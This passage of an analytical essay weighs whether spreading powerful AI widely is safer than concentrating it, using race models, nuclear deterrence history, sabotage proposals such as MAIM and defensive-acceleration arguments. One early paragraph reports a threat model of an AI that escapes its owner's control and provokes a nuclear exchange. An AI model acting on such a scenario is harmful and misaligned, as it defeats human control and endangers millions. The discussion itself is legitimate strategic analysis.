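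According to Herd, the writer Eli Tyre reaches a similar conclusion more systematically by asking what kind of fighting a war between powerful AIs would settle into. Tyre argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act becomes necessary if the fighting favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone can develop and use the means cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these assumptions are reasonable because of adverse selection. The aggressor chooses how to fight, so even if nine methods out of ten favour the defender, the aggressor will look for the tenth.

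An aggressor will use the best available method of attack, so the average weapon is a poor measure of safety. But even the best method may not be good enough to beat everyone, and defenders can concentrate on the tenth method too once they know about it.

According to Herd, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion but is concerned with AI that has escaped its owner's control. Byrnes focuses on near-term attacks, before people have strengthened their networks and other defences, and particularly on an AI that provokes a full nuclear exchange. Such an AI would not need its own decisive weapon, because it could get governments to use theirs. Herd considers this less likely, since he expects AI to follow instructions reasonably well and the first groups that control it to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

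This disagreement matters for the choice between many holders and few. If Byrnes is right, the danger comes partly from the number of AIs that might escape, even if their owners are decent, whereas on Herd's view it comes from the owners.

### Why a good first holder might not stop the rest

A commenter on Herd's post noticed a problem with saying both that the first attacker wins and that a pivotal act is too difficult. If one owner can defeat everyone else and keep them from building new AIs, a well-meaning owner can do it first. If no owner can, an attacker can't stay in power either, because somebody will build another AI and displace them.

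Herd accepts that the same abilities make both possible, but replies that good people are less likely to use them. A decent owner doesn't begin by ordering an AI to hide and build a robot army, and will hesitate to risk mass destruction even when it would work. A more selfish owner gives the order more easily. The worst owner therefore tends to act first, while better ones delay until acting would cause even more bloodshed.

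This is a plausible account of people's characters, but it weakens the original argument, because the technology now leads to disaster only if well-meaning owners wait too long. They might act sooner if they have read Herd's post. Herd now thinks the first group or groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if doing so is risky.

The early nuclear age gives some support to the idea that whoever first gets a decisive weapon will wait rather than attack. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Moral reluctance was one reason, but the American stockpile was also small at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The bomb was not decisive enough to prevent a rival from arming, which fits the commenter's point that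 prevention and conquest are hard in the same circumstances.

A successful pivotal act would also end equal empowerment. In the best outcome of Herd's story, a decent group gains a monopoly and everyone else has to trust it. That group, and whoever takes it over later, would then pose all the dangers of concentrated power.

### A simple model of the race

A made-up model shows how much the number of contenders matters when a good first holder might stop the others. Suppose many contenders are trying to build the same decisive weapon and all work equally fast. A share *q* are malign, meaning they would use it for mass killing, and the rest are benign.

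The first to succeed is then a random pick from all contenders, so the chance that the first holder is malign is *q*. If one contender in a thousand is malign, that chance is 0.1%, whether there are ten contenders or a million. Adding contenders only makes the first success come sooner. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding in any year, the first success takes about a century on average with ten contenders, but only a year or two with a thousand.

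This contradicts the counting argument, in which a million holders are 100,000 times as dangerous as ten. That argument assumes every holder has a chance to attack, but the first holder to use a decisive weapon may prevent the others from attacking.

Whether others get a turn depends on what a benign first holder does. Let *b* be the chance that a benign holder, on getting the weapon, stops everyone who has not yet succeeded. Each arrival then has three possible results. The new holder is malign, with probability *q*, or is benign and ends the race, with probability *b*(1 − *q*), or is benign and lets it go on. With an unlimited supply of contenders, the race must eventually end in one of the first two ways, so

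chance that a malign holder eventually appears = *q* / (*q* + *b*(1 − *q*))

If *b* is zero, a malign holder is certain to appear eventually. If *b* is 10% and *q* is 0.1%, the chance that one appears is about 1%. If the number of contenders is limited, the race can also end with everybody holding the weapon and none of them malign.

| Chance that each benign holder stops the rest | Chance of a malign holder with ten contenders | With 1,000 | With a million |
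|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0.65% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*These figures assume that 0.1% of contenders are malign.*

The number of contenders matters enormously when nobody can or will stop the others, but it matters little once each benign holder has even a 10% chance of doing so. At 10%, the character of the contenders matters much more than their number. The ten would be as dangerous as the million if 0.15% of them were malign instead of 0.1%. The break-even ratio has fallen from 100,000 to about 1.5, and the processes that bring ruthless people to power could easily make the ten that much more likely to be malign.

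A million contenders are surely harder to stop than ten, because somebody would have to find them all, but the rows assume that both are equally easy to stop. If each benign holder has a 10% chance of stopping nine others but only a 0.01% chance of stopping a million, the risk is 0.65% in the small race and 91% in the large one. People who think the number of contenders doesn't matter in a race therefore need to explain how one holder could police a million others. The most likely means is the kind of worldwide surveillance that Bostrom and Herd both discuss.

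Malign contenders may also work faster, perhaps because they skip safety tests. If they are ten times as fast as the others, the chance that the first holder is malign rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The reluctance to act that Herd describes affects the model differently, by lowering *b*.

The share of malign actors may not stay fixed either. *War or peace?*, a study of how people behave without an authority over them, models individuals who learn from repeated encounters and adjust how they treat others. Depending on where they start, they can settle into peace or war, and a small percentage of people who seek to dominate can be enough to cause war. The nicer individuals gradually copy the nasty ones. A race decided by a single blow leaves little time for such learning, but a long period of threats and sabotage before the blow might leave plenty.

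Another weakness of the model is that it treats a malign person who gets the weapon late as just as dangerous as one who gets it early. Someone who gets the weapon after 500 others have it faces 500 people who might strike back. Herd would say this makes no difference, because whoever attacks first wins, regardless of who got the weapon first. If he is wrong, a large group of benign holders could itself be a protection, provided enough of them keep *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after being attacked.

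### Whether equality lasts once someone is ahead

The case for equal empowerment requires contenders to start roughly equal and stay that way. In Tullock's formula, each contender's chance of winning depends on the ratio between their efforts, so the danger of a given lead depends on how fast everyone is improving.

Suppose two AI projects improve at the same rate and one is five months behind, which is within the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for open-weight models in cyber capability. If their abilities double every ten months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable and wins 59% of the time if *m* is 1, or 80% if *m* is 4. If their abilities instead double every month, the same five-month lead makes the leader 32 times as capable, and it wins 97% of the time even if *m* is only 1.

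So a lead that was harmless for years could become decisive without getting any longer, if progress speeds up. This is why self-improving AI is a special worry in the race argument. It also means that spreading each advance to everyone a few months late does less to preserve equality when progress is fast.

*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which each contender can choose between a safe method and a risky one. The follower uses the risky method to try to catch up, however low its average return, but drops out once the leader is far enough ahead. The leader never uses the risky method if its average return is low.

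Unlike a company, which loses some money if it drops out of a race, a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy next year could attack now with the weapons it already has. The model does not include this option. It does suggest that the most dangerous time may be when a follower is clearly losing but still has a chance, because reckless methods then look worthwhile. Greater inequality could therefore be safer than slight inequality, at least for anyone who can trust the leader.

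Some forces instead help the side that is behind. UCLA's memorial page *Jack Hirshleifer* quotes his 1991 finding that the poorer side in a conflict generally has reason to put more into fighting, so conflict can make incomes more equal. North Korea, for example, is poor and has nuclear weapons. Followers can also copy or steal what the leader has discovered, which is usually cheaper than discovering it. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that the private gain from learning something first need not match its value to society. People may therefore spend far too much on getting ahead, even when the knowledge would reach everyone soon afterwards.

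None of this settles whether a leader would stay ahead permanently. The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons in four years. A lead in AI might last longer because AI systems, unlike atomic bombs, already do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

### Two companies that found the same kind of secret

Something resembling the start of such a race became public in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

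Both companies reported the discoveries to the US government. They restricted access to the findings, tightened the security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect newer encryption standards, and both companies brought their own move to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the centre's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

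Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to have decided what to keep secret based on how much harm publication could do.

The case is good evidence that more than one group can make the same dangerous discovery when they have similar tools. A benign discoverer who keeps quiet can't count on being the only one who knows. The companies made this point when they noted that laboratories outside America also do research. They are not publishing exact discovery dates, so it is unknown how close the race was. "In recent months" could mean the finds were days or half a year apart.

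It is also a real example of powerful companies holding back, but it is weak evidence of how many other discoverers would. Even if half of all discoverers would misuse such a secret, two chosen at random would both hold back a quarter of the time. The two companies are also too alike to represent discoverers in general. Both are American, sell similar products, depend on the internet's security and would face ruin if caught using the flaws. A criminal group or intelligence agency that made the same discovery would have no reason to announce it, so the public hears mostly about the discoverers who behaved well.

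There is also no sign that the discovery is a decisive weapon. The companies and the British agency see no immediate threat. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government have identified the affected standards or revealed whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Reading other people's messages would not in itself kill anyone, although an attacker could also use broken encryption to sabotage vital services.

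The most useful part of the case is how the companies tried to protect everyone else. Neither company could stop other laboratories from finding the flaws, but this was not necessary, because people can make the secret worthless by replacing the old encryption. In the model, this raises *b* without conquest. Replacing the encryption takes time, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers expect the attacks to improve. This approach also works only because better encryption already exists, and for some weapons there may be no better defense to switch to.

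## Whether fear of retaliation works when many can strike

Fear may lead people who can all kill one another to hold back or to strike first. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected them to strike first. He argued in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that people are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others. Because people have about the same ability, they have about the same hope of getting what they want, and two people who want something they can't share become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the safest course is to attack first. Even people content with what they have must do this, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake.

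Hobbes's remedy for the war of all against all was a ruler strong enough to keep everybody in awe. He saw that rulers fear one another too, and compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. But he found mutual fear among a few armed rulers tolerable, because their subjects could still work and trade behind the forts and were much less miserable than people would be where everybody fears everybody.

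John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) contains a reply to this kind of argument, though Locke was mainly answering Robert Filmer. Locke thought that people who accept an absolute ruler for the sake of safety protect themselves from polecats and foxes but let lions eat them. He argued that being at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse than being at the mercy of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's will may be no better than anyone else's and his force is 100,000 times as great.

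Locke argued that one man commanding 100,000 others is more dangerous than 100,000 men acting separately. That holds if they fight with swords, but if each man had a pathogen that spreads by itself, any one of them could do as much harm as the commander. Locke also believed that everyone has the right to punish wrongdoers where there is no government. Supporters of equal empowerment similarly hope that giving everyone the power to punish would deter attacks, but people can only punish an attacker they can find.

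### What a threat of punishment needs

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished deterrence from defence. A good defence convinces attackers that they will fail. Deterrence can protect even a defenceless victim, because the attacker expects to suffer more from retaliation than the attack is worth. This requires that somebody can identify the attacker, that the attacker values something others can destroy, and that the attacker cannot disarm everyone who would retaliate.

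The last of these conditions is what strategists mean by second-strike capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much it matters between two nuclear powers:

smallest prize worth attacking for = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Here *I* is the cost of launching the attack, *D* is the damage that retaliation would do to the attacker, and π is the chance that the first strike destroys the victim's weapons before the victim can use them. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 99% chance of disarming the victim, the prize must be worth about 11 to justify attacking. At 90% it must be worth about 112, and at 50% about 1,000.

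A small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter an attack if the retaliation would be terrible, a point Waltz stressed. In 1962 the American air force promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee 100%. Waltz thought a minor nuclear state could deter attack with ten real weapons and ten dummies, because no general could promise to find them all.

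### From two holders to a million

If π is the chance of escaping punishment for any reason, the same formula shows what happens as the number of holders grows. Suppose each of the other holders independently has a 10% chance of surviving the attack and hitting back.

| Number of holders | Chance of escaping punishment | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 112 |
| Nine | 43% | about 1,325 |
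| A million, if others can trace every attack | practically nil | no prize is large enough |
| A million, if others can trace one attack in 1,000 | 99.9% | about 2 |

The best argument for having many holders of power is that an attacker might disarm one victim but could hardly disarm 999,999 people. Waltz similarly argued that even a state that attacks a non-nuclear neighbour can't be sure how the other nuclear powers will react. But the advantage disappears if nobody can tell who attacked.

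A nuclear-armed state that is attacked knows who did it if only one other state has the weapons, but it has eight suspects if nine states have them, although a missile can be tracked back to where it came from. Waltz doubted that any government would try an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could never be sure of staying anonymous. He added that an openly hostile state, such as Libya at the time, would have to be careful what it said, since the victim of somebody else's attack might blame it. That may restrain openly hostile governments, but a quiet attacker could exploit the suspicion that falls on them.

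Suppose investigators have a test that always matches the guilty holder and wrongly matches one innocent holder in 1,000. With eight suspects, the chance that it also matches an innocent one is about 0.7%. With a million suspects, it matches the attacker and about 1,000 innocent people. Punishing all of them would still frighten would-be attackers, but nearly all of the people punished would be innocent. An attack using a disease may be even harder to trace, because the disease can spread for days before anyone notices it and may look like a natural outbreak.

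Governments also have more to lose than most attackers. Waltz pointed out that over a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and over a quarter of Syria's in three, and asked what government would risk losses on that scale. Even rulers whom outsiders considered irrational, such as Uganda's Idi Amin and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, became cautious when punishment might have removed them from power.

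A lone attacker has no cities to retaliate against. Others can threaten the attacker with prison or death, but that won't deter someone who wants to die. The formula also assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation gains nothing, which is reasonable for a government that wants territory but not for someone whose aim is the killing itself.

A million holders would also struggle to deter one another, because nobody can use a nuclear bomb or a plague to punish one person in a block of flats without killing the neighbours. In practice the police would have to punish the attacker with ordinary weapons, and they could do that just as well if the other 999,999 people had no means of mass killing. Spreading such weapons adds to deterrence mainly when the attacker is a state or a group with its own territory.

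A head of government may also face disobedience. Waltz found it easy to believe that Hitler, facing defeat in 1945, would have fired nuclear weapons if he had had them, but gave two reasons to doubt it. Other countries would avoid driving a nuclear power to such desperation, and a ruler who is clearly losing may lose his authority. Hitler apparently ordered the use of gas early that year, and nobody carried out the order. Waltz wrote that "one man alone does not make war," but a person with a weapon that needs no crew can attack without anyone else's obedience.

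Hobbes's worry about striking first also gets worse as the number of holders grows. Two holders make one pair who might fear each other, nine make 36 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Most of those pairs would be strangers with no quarrel, but a holder who wanted to feel safe would still have to trust or watch far more people.

### How much more careful each holder must become

More holders can mean less danger if each one becomes careful enough. As long as the total risk is small, it falls only if the risk per holder falls faster than 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of holders. When the number of nuclear states grows from two to nine, each must become less than 2/9 as likely to attack. If the number of holders grows from two to a million, each must become less than 1/500,000 as likely.

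Showing that nuclear weapons make governments careful is therefore not enough. A model has to predict how much the risk per country changes, as well as the direction. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito modelled the effect of new nuclear states in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), they warned against trusting such models too far and concluded that most models in economics and political science can't predict the size of that change.

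A made-up example shows why the size of the deterrent effect matters. Suppose each of two holders has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, and each additional holder reduces everyone's chance of attacking by the same percentage.

| Fall in per-holder risk with each additional holder | Two holders | Nine holders | Thirty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
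| 20% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.06 |

*The figures are expected attacks per century.*

Everyone becomes more careful in all three rows, yet going from two holders to nine can triple the danger or slightly reduce it. In the middle row, thirty holders are safer than two, but the danger first rises to more than double its starting level at nine or ten holders.

The risk per holder also cannot keep falling forever, because threats would not deter some people. Bostrom's guess about the size of this "apocalyptic residual" implied a yearly risk of about 1 in 50 million per person. At that rate, even if deterrence worked perfectly on everybody else, a million holders would still produce an attack every 50 years on average, and eight billion would produce 160 a year.

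One attack every 50 years is close to the rate for nine governments that each use nuclear weapons once in 500 years, roughly the historical rate per government. On these numbers, a million holders would be about as safe as the nine governments, but only if deterrence were perfect. The governments' rate comes from a single year, 1945, when nobody could retaliate. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since a second one acquired them.

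Fear of retaliation doesn't prevent accidents either, and Brito and Intriligator think accidents probably matter most. If so, a debate about whether new holders would choose to attack leaves out most of the danger.

### Waltz and Sagan

The spread of nuclear weapons among countries is the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. In his essay subtitled "More May Be Better", Waltz mainly argues that gradual spread is better than no spread or rapid spread. Nuclear weapons had made their owners cautious for 35 years, and he saw no reason why new owners would be different. He expected weak states to be more careful than strong ones, since a few bombs could destroy a weak state.

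Waltz's argument gives little support to the case for a million holders, though. He imagined ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states, and he wanted the weapons to spread slowly so that each new owner had time to adjust to having them. He also believed that two great powers make for a more peaceful world than several do. He thought that having several made it hard for anyone to see clearly what was going on, while there were still too few for anyone to ignore it. His case for more nuclear states assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep dominating the others.

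His idea of safety was also limited. He accepted that a minor nuclear state might one day use its weapons, but wrote that "the world will not end" if one does. That claim is reasonable for a small nuclear arsenal, although many people would still die. The claim isn't true of a weapon that can spread from one attack to the whole world.

The transition to a world with more nuclear states can also be dangerous, because an existing power may attack a new one before its weapons are ready. The Americans and the Soviets both considered striking China's early nuclear facilities, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981. Waltz thought that such attacks achieve little, and that the Israeli strike made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it.

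The political scientist Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a 1995 book, replied that organisations control the weapons, not a single cautious person. Waltz had set three requirements for a deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack, it must not have to fire early in response to a possible false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without permission. He thought new nuclear states would meet all three. Sagan cites as evidence against this the series of mishaps that even the United States has had, despite its money and experience.

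Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, describes a false alarm on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. Reports arrived close together that 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British jet had been shot down there, and that unidentified jets were over Turkey. The 100 fighters were actually a few planes escorting Syria's president home from Moscow. The British jet had come down with mechanical trouble, and the jets over Turkey were a flock of geese. People took three unrelated reports for one attack because they were already expecting an attack.

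Nobody knows how close such incidents came to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, but does not estimate how close each came to disaster, because experts disagree so much. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. According to other accounts, the submarine was never close to firing. If the first account is right, the incident supports both Sagan, because the order nearly led to disaster, and Waltz, because one officer's caution prevented it.

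Safety and deterrence also conflict. Baum and his co-authors explain that forces ready to launch at short notice are probably better at deterring an attack, but more likely to be launched by mistake. False alarms are a particular problem as numbers grow, because each new holder is another source of alarms for all the others. If every pair of nuclear states were hostile, going from two states to nine would multiply the opportunities for a false alarm by 36, while the number of states would grow only 4.5 times. That overstates the problem, since some pairs, such as Britain and France, are not hostile, but it shows why accidents could rise faster than the number of holders.

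I find Sagan's side of the argument more useful for thinking about large numbers.

Waltz expected any country able to build a bomb to have trained scientists and engineers to look after it, but a million people who each held one would have no such staff.

### What statistics can and cannot show

Political scientists have used data on crises and wars to test whether nuclear weapons deter attack, and the results Sanaei reviews conflict. Some studies find that having nuclear weapons makes no appreciable difference to how often countries get into crises. Another finds that countries are more likely to be attacked before they acquire the weapons and much less likely afterwards. Others support the "stability-instability paradox", in which nuclear weapons prevent big wars but encourage small clashes. Bell and Miller's re-evaluation finds little evidence for either half of the paradox, though it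 does find that nuclear states are more likely to target weaker opponents.

The evidence is confusing partly because governments that expect a war have more reason to want nuclear weapons. A link between the weapons and conflict may therefore run in either direction. Very few states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945, so the studies have to measure lesser disputes instead.

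There is especially little evidence for comparing a world of two nuclear powers with a world of nine. The world had exactly two for only about three years, from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the first British one in 1952. Three years without a nuclear attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 63%. The 74 years without one since then lower that limit to about 4%. These figures can't show whether the risk rose or fell as more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

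Sanaei also tested the idea that poor control over nuclear weapons has two opposite effects. It deters challengers, because a small dispute might turn nuclear without anyone ordering it, but it also makes the nuclear state's own leaders more reluctant to fight back if challenged. The data on low-level disputes supported both predictions, although Sanaei had to estimate the quality of control indirectly. If this is right, some of the deterrence that Waltz admired comes from the poor control that worried Sagan.

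### Deterrence for great powers, restrictions for everyone else

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want great powers to deter one another from seizing control of the world with AI, but they want non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They think whether a technology should spread depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

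They call the deterrence part *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state tries to build superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles aimed at its data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter any state from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

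The resemblance is limited because MAIM relies on striking before the danger arrives rather than on retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges this and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Striking first avoids the problem of tracing an attacker, since the saboteurs only have to find a data centre. It also brings back Hobbes's problem, because each side's safety depends on acting first.

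Saboteurs have to know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence reliable and think AI clearly lacks four of them. AI improves in small steps, without a line as unmistakable as a missile launch. Rivals may not see the progress, may not know who is behind an AI attack, and don't yet share an understanding of the rules. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan acknowledges. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that a mutual-sabotage regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

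Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one red line is clear enough: a large fleet of AI systems that designs its own successors without human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also point out that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

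Another objection is that sabotage may not be much of a punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed. If so, a state may as well try even if its secret project has only a 20% chance of escaping sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that rivals could escalate if it kept going. Both points strengthen the deterrent, but the second makes it depend partly on a threat of war.

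War is also the main danger if sabotage goes wrong. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to sabotage by stealth, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. More players would make that situation harder to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

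The underlying disagreement is about whether AI would be a decisive weapon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that it would, leaving the loser of the race without a second strike, much as Herd argues. Wildeford and Delaney think countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even against a more advanced AI power. If so, a country that fell behind would have less reason to start a war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a good deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

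Delaney later put numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would respond with sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that even someone who takes the plan seriously shouldn't count on it.

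The plan does not make deterrence work among a million people. Its deterrence depends on projects needing enormous data centres, which rivals can find and hit. Once people can run a dangerous model on ordinary computers, there is no such target, so the plan also needs non-proliferation. A balance between great powers also does little for people whose own government wants to kill them, since a rival would have to risk war to save them.

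Some more recent proposals try to make striking first unnecessary. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare counters to any weapons a rival's AI produces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive falling behind has much less reason to attack the leader.

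## Whether a peaceful majority can defend against a few attackers

The best argument for equal empowerment is that defenders would far outnumber attackers. Most people are peaceful, so if everyone has about the same abilities, the people who want to stop an attack should usually defeat the few who want to carry one out. A good defence protects people even from attackers whom no threat would deter.

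### OpenAI's founders and an early critic

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made this argument in December 2015, when they launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would share its AI with everybody. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether sharing it would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humanity can contain its bad members because most humans are good, and that many AIs would similarly "work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

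The blogger Scott Alexander answered with a story in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In the 1920s, a group of rich and clever people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists find a kind of bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a builder who makes a mistake usually blows up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

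Peaceful people can also cause a catastrophe through carelessness. Alexander was more worried about people who would rush to build a superhuman AI that nobody could control than about people who would use one for evil. He argued that if researchers publish everything, the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because there would then be many AIs of about equal ability. He expected a sudden jump instead, but AI has improved over eleven years without going from animal to superhuman intelligence in a month, which weakens this part of his reply. OpenAI has also given up on sharing everything and keeps its strongest models closed. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Alexander's later blog Astral Codex Ten, gives more weight to the case for openness.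 It calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but warns that they make it impossible to keep criminals from using the AI.

Slow progress doesn't show that Altman was right, though. A peaceful majority can contain ordinary criminals partly because they can do only limited harm before somebody responds, so it might not be able to contain someone who can kill millions before anyone notices.

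### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin makes a more careful version of the argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it *d/acc*, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" stands for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralisation". In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described d/acc as a democratic way of choosing technologies that shift the balance towards defence.

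Buterin's essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025) is mainly about keeping governments, companies and mobs from becoming too strong. He wants technology and control over it to spread more widely, but acknowledges that more people could then cause a catastrophe. He therefore proposes building defences that keep up with new methods of attack and making them openly available to everyone. People would then have less reason to accept concentrated power for the sake of security.

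In 2015, Altman expected the good majority to win with whatever technology came along. Buterin instead wants people to choose technologies that let the majority win. His argument is better, but it is a plan for making equal empowerment safe and doesn't show that it already is. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* calls the plan unviable, arguing that a single cheap weapon that nobody can defend against would defeat it.

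### When defensive efforts add up

Both versions assume that the efforts of peaceful people add up against each attack. Outnumbering the attackers isn't enough. Suppose one person in a million would attack. There are 999,999 peaceful people for each attacker, whether a million people have the technology or eight billion do. But the first group contains one attacker and the second contains 8,000. If the peaceful people have to divide their efforts among the attackers, each attack is equally likely to succeed in either group, so the larger group suffers 8,000 times as many successful attacks.

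Equal empowerment makes people safer only if one person's work can help against many attacks. Software patches are the clearest example. Once someone finds a flaw and a programmer fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is protected from anyone who might have exploited it. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues on similar grounds that more of the best researchers should be able to study advanced AI, because "safety is error correction". His argument works for errors that people can find and fix before anyone exploits them.

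Small chances of detection can add up too. Suppose each person who has a dangerous technology is equally likely to plot an attack, and each of the others has a 1-in-100,000 chance of noticing any given plot in time to stop it.

| People with the technology | Plots that nobody notices | Successful attacks, compared with ten people | The same, if 1% of plots are impossible to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
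| Ten | 99.99% | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| One million | 0.005% | 4.5 | 1,000 |
| Two million | practically none | 0.0004 | 2,000 |

If every plot leaves clues, a world where two million people have the technology is far safer than one where ten do, although one where 100,000 do is far less safe than either. The advantage of two million over ten disappears if even one plot in a hundred leaves nothing to notice, because extra observers don't help with those plots and extra attackers produce more of them. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a single undetected release of a pathogen is such a problem for the peaceful-majority argument. The example also assumes that only people with the technology can notice a plot. An attacker's landlord or sister might also notice one, so some of this protection is available without spreading the technology.

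Hirshleifer also studied how people's efforts combine, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest section. He also imagined a city with several anti-missile batteries that all fire at one incoming missile, where the city's safety depends only on the best shot.

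Inventing a vaccine, like shooting down the missile, only has to be done well once. A few excellent laboratories can do it, so the need for a vaccine is not a reason to give everyone a laboratory. Using the vaccine is different, because each person who takes it also protects others. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, the disease stops spreading once two thirds of people are immune. If each would infect 15, roughly the figure for measles, 93% must be immune. Even if a peaceful majority of 90% all took a perfect vaccine, such a disease could still spread.

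### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

AI could make both attackers and defenders more capable, so it matters which side gains more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that in two simple models, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One model is about *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them and the defenders' effort is enough to find *D*, then

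expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither *A* nor *D* is greater than *N*. The second part of the formula, (*N* − *D*) / *N*, is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. Suppose a system has ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two will probably find different flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

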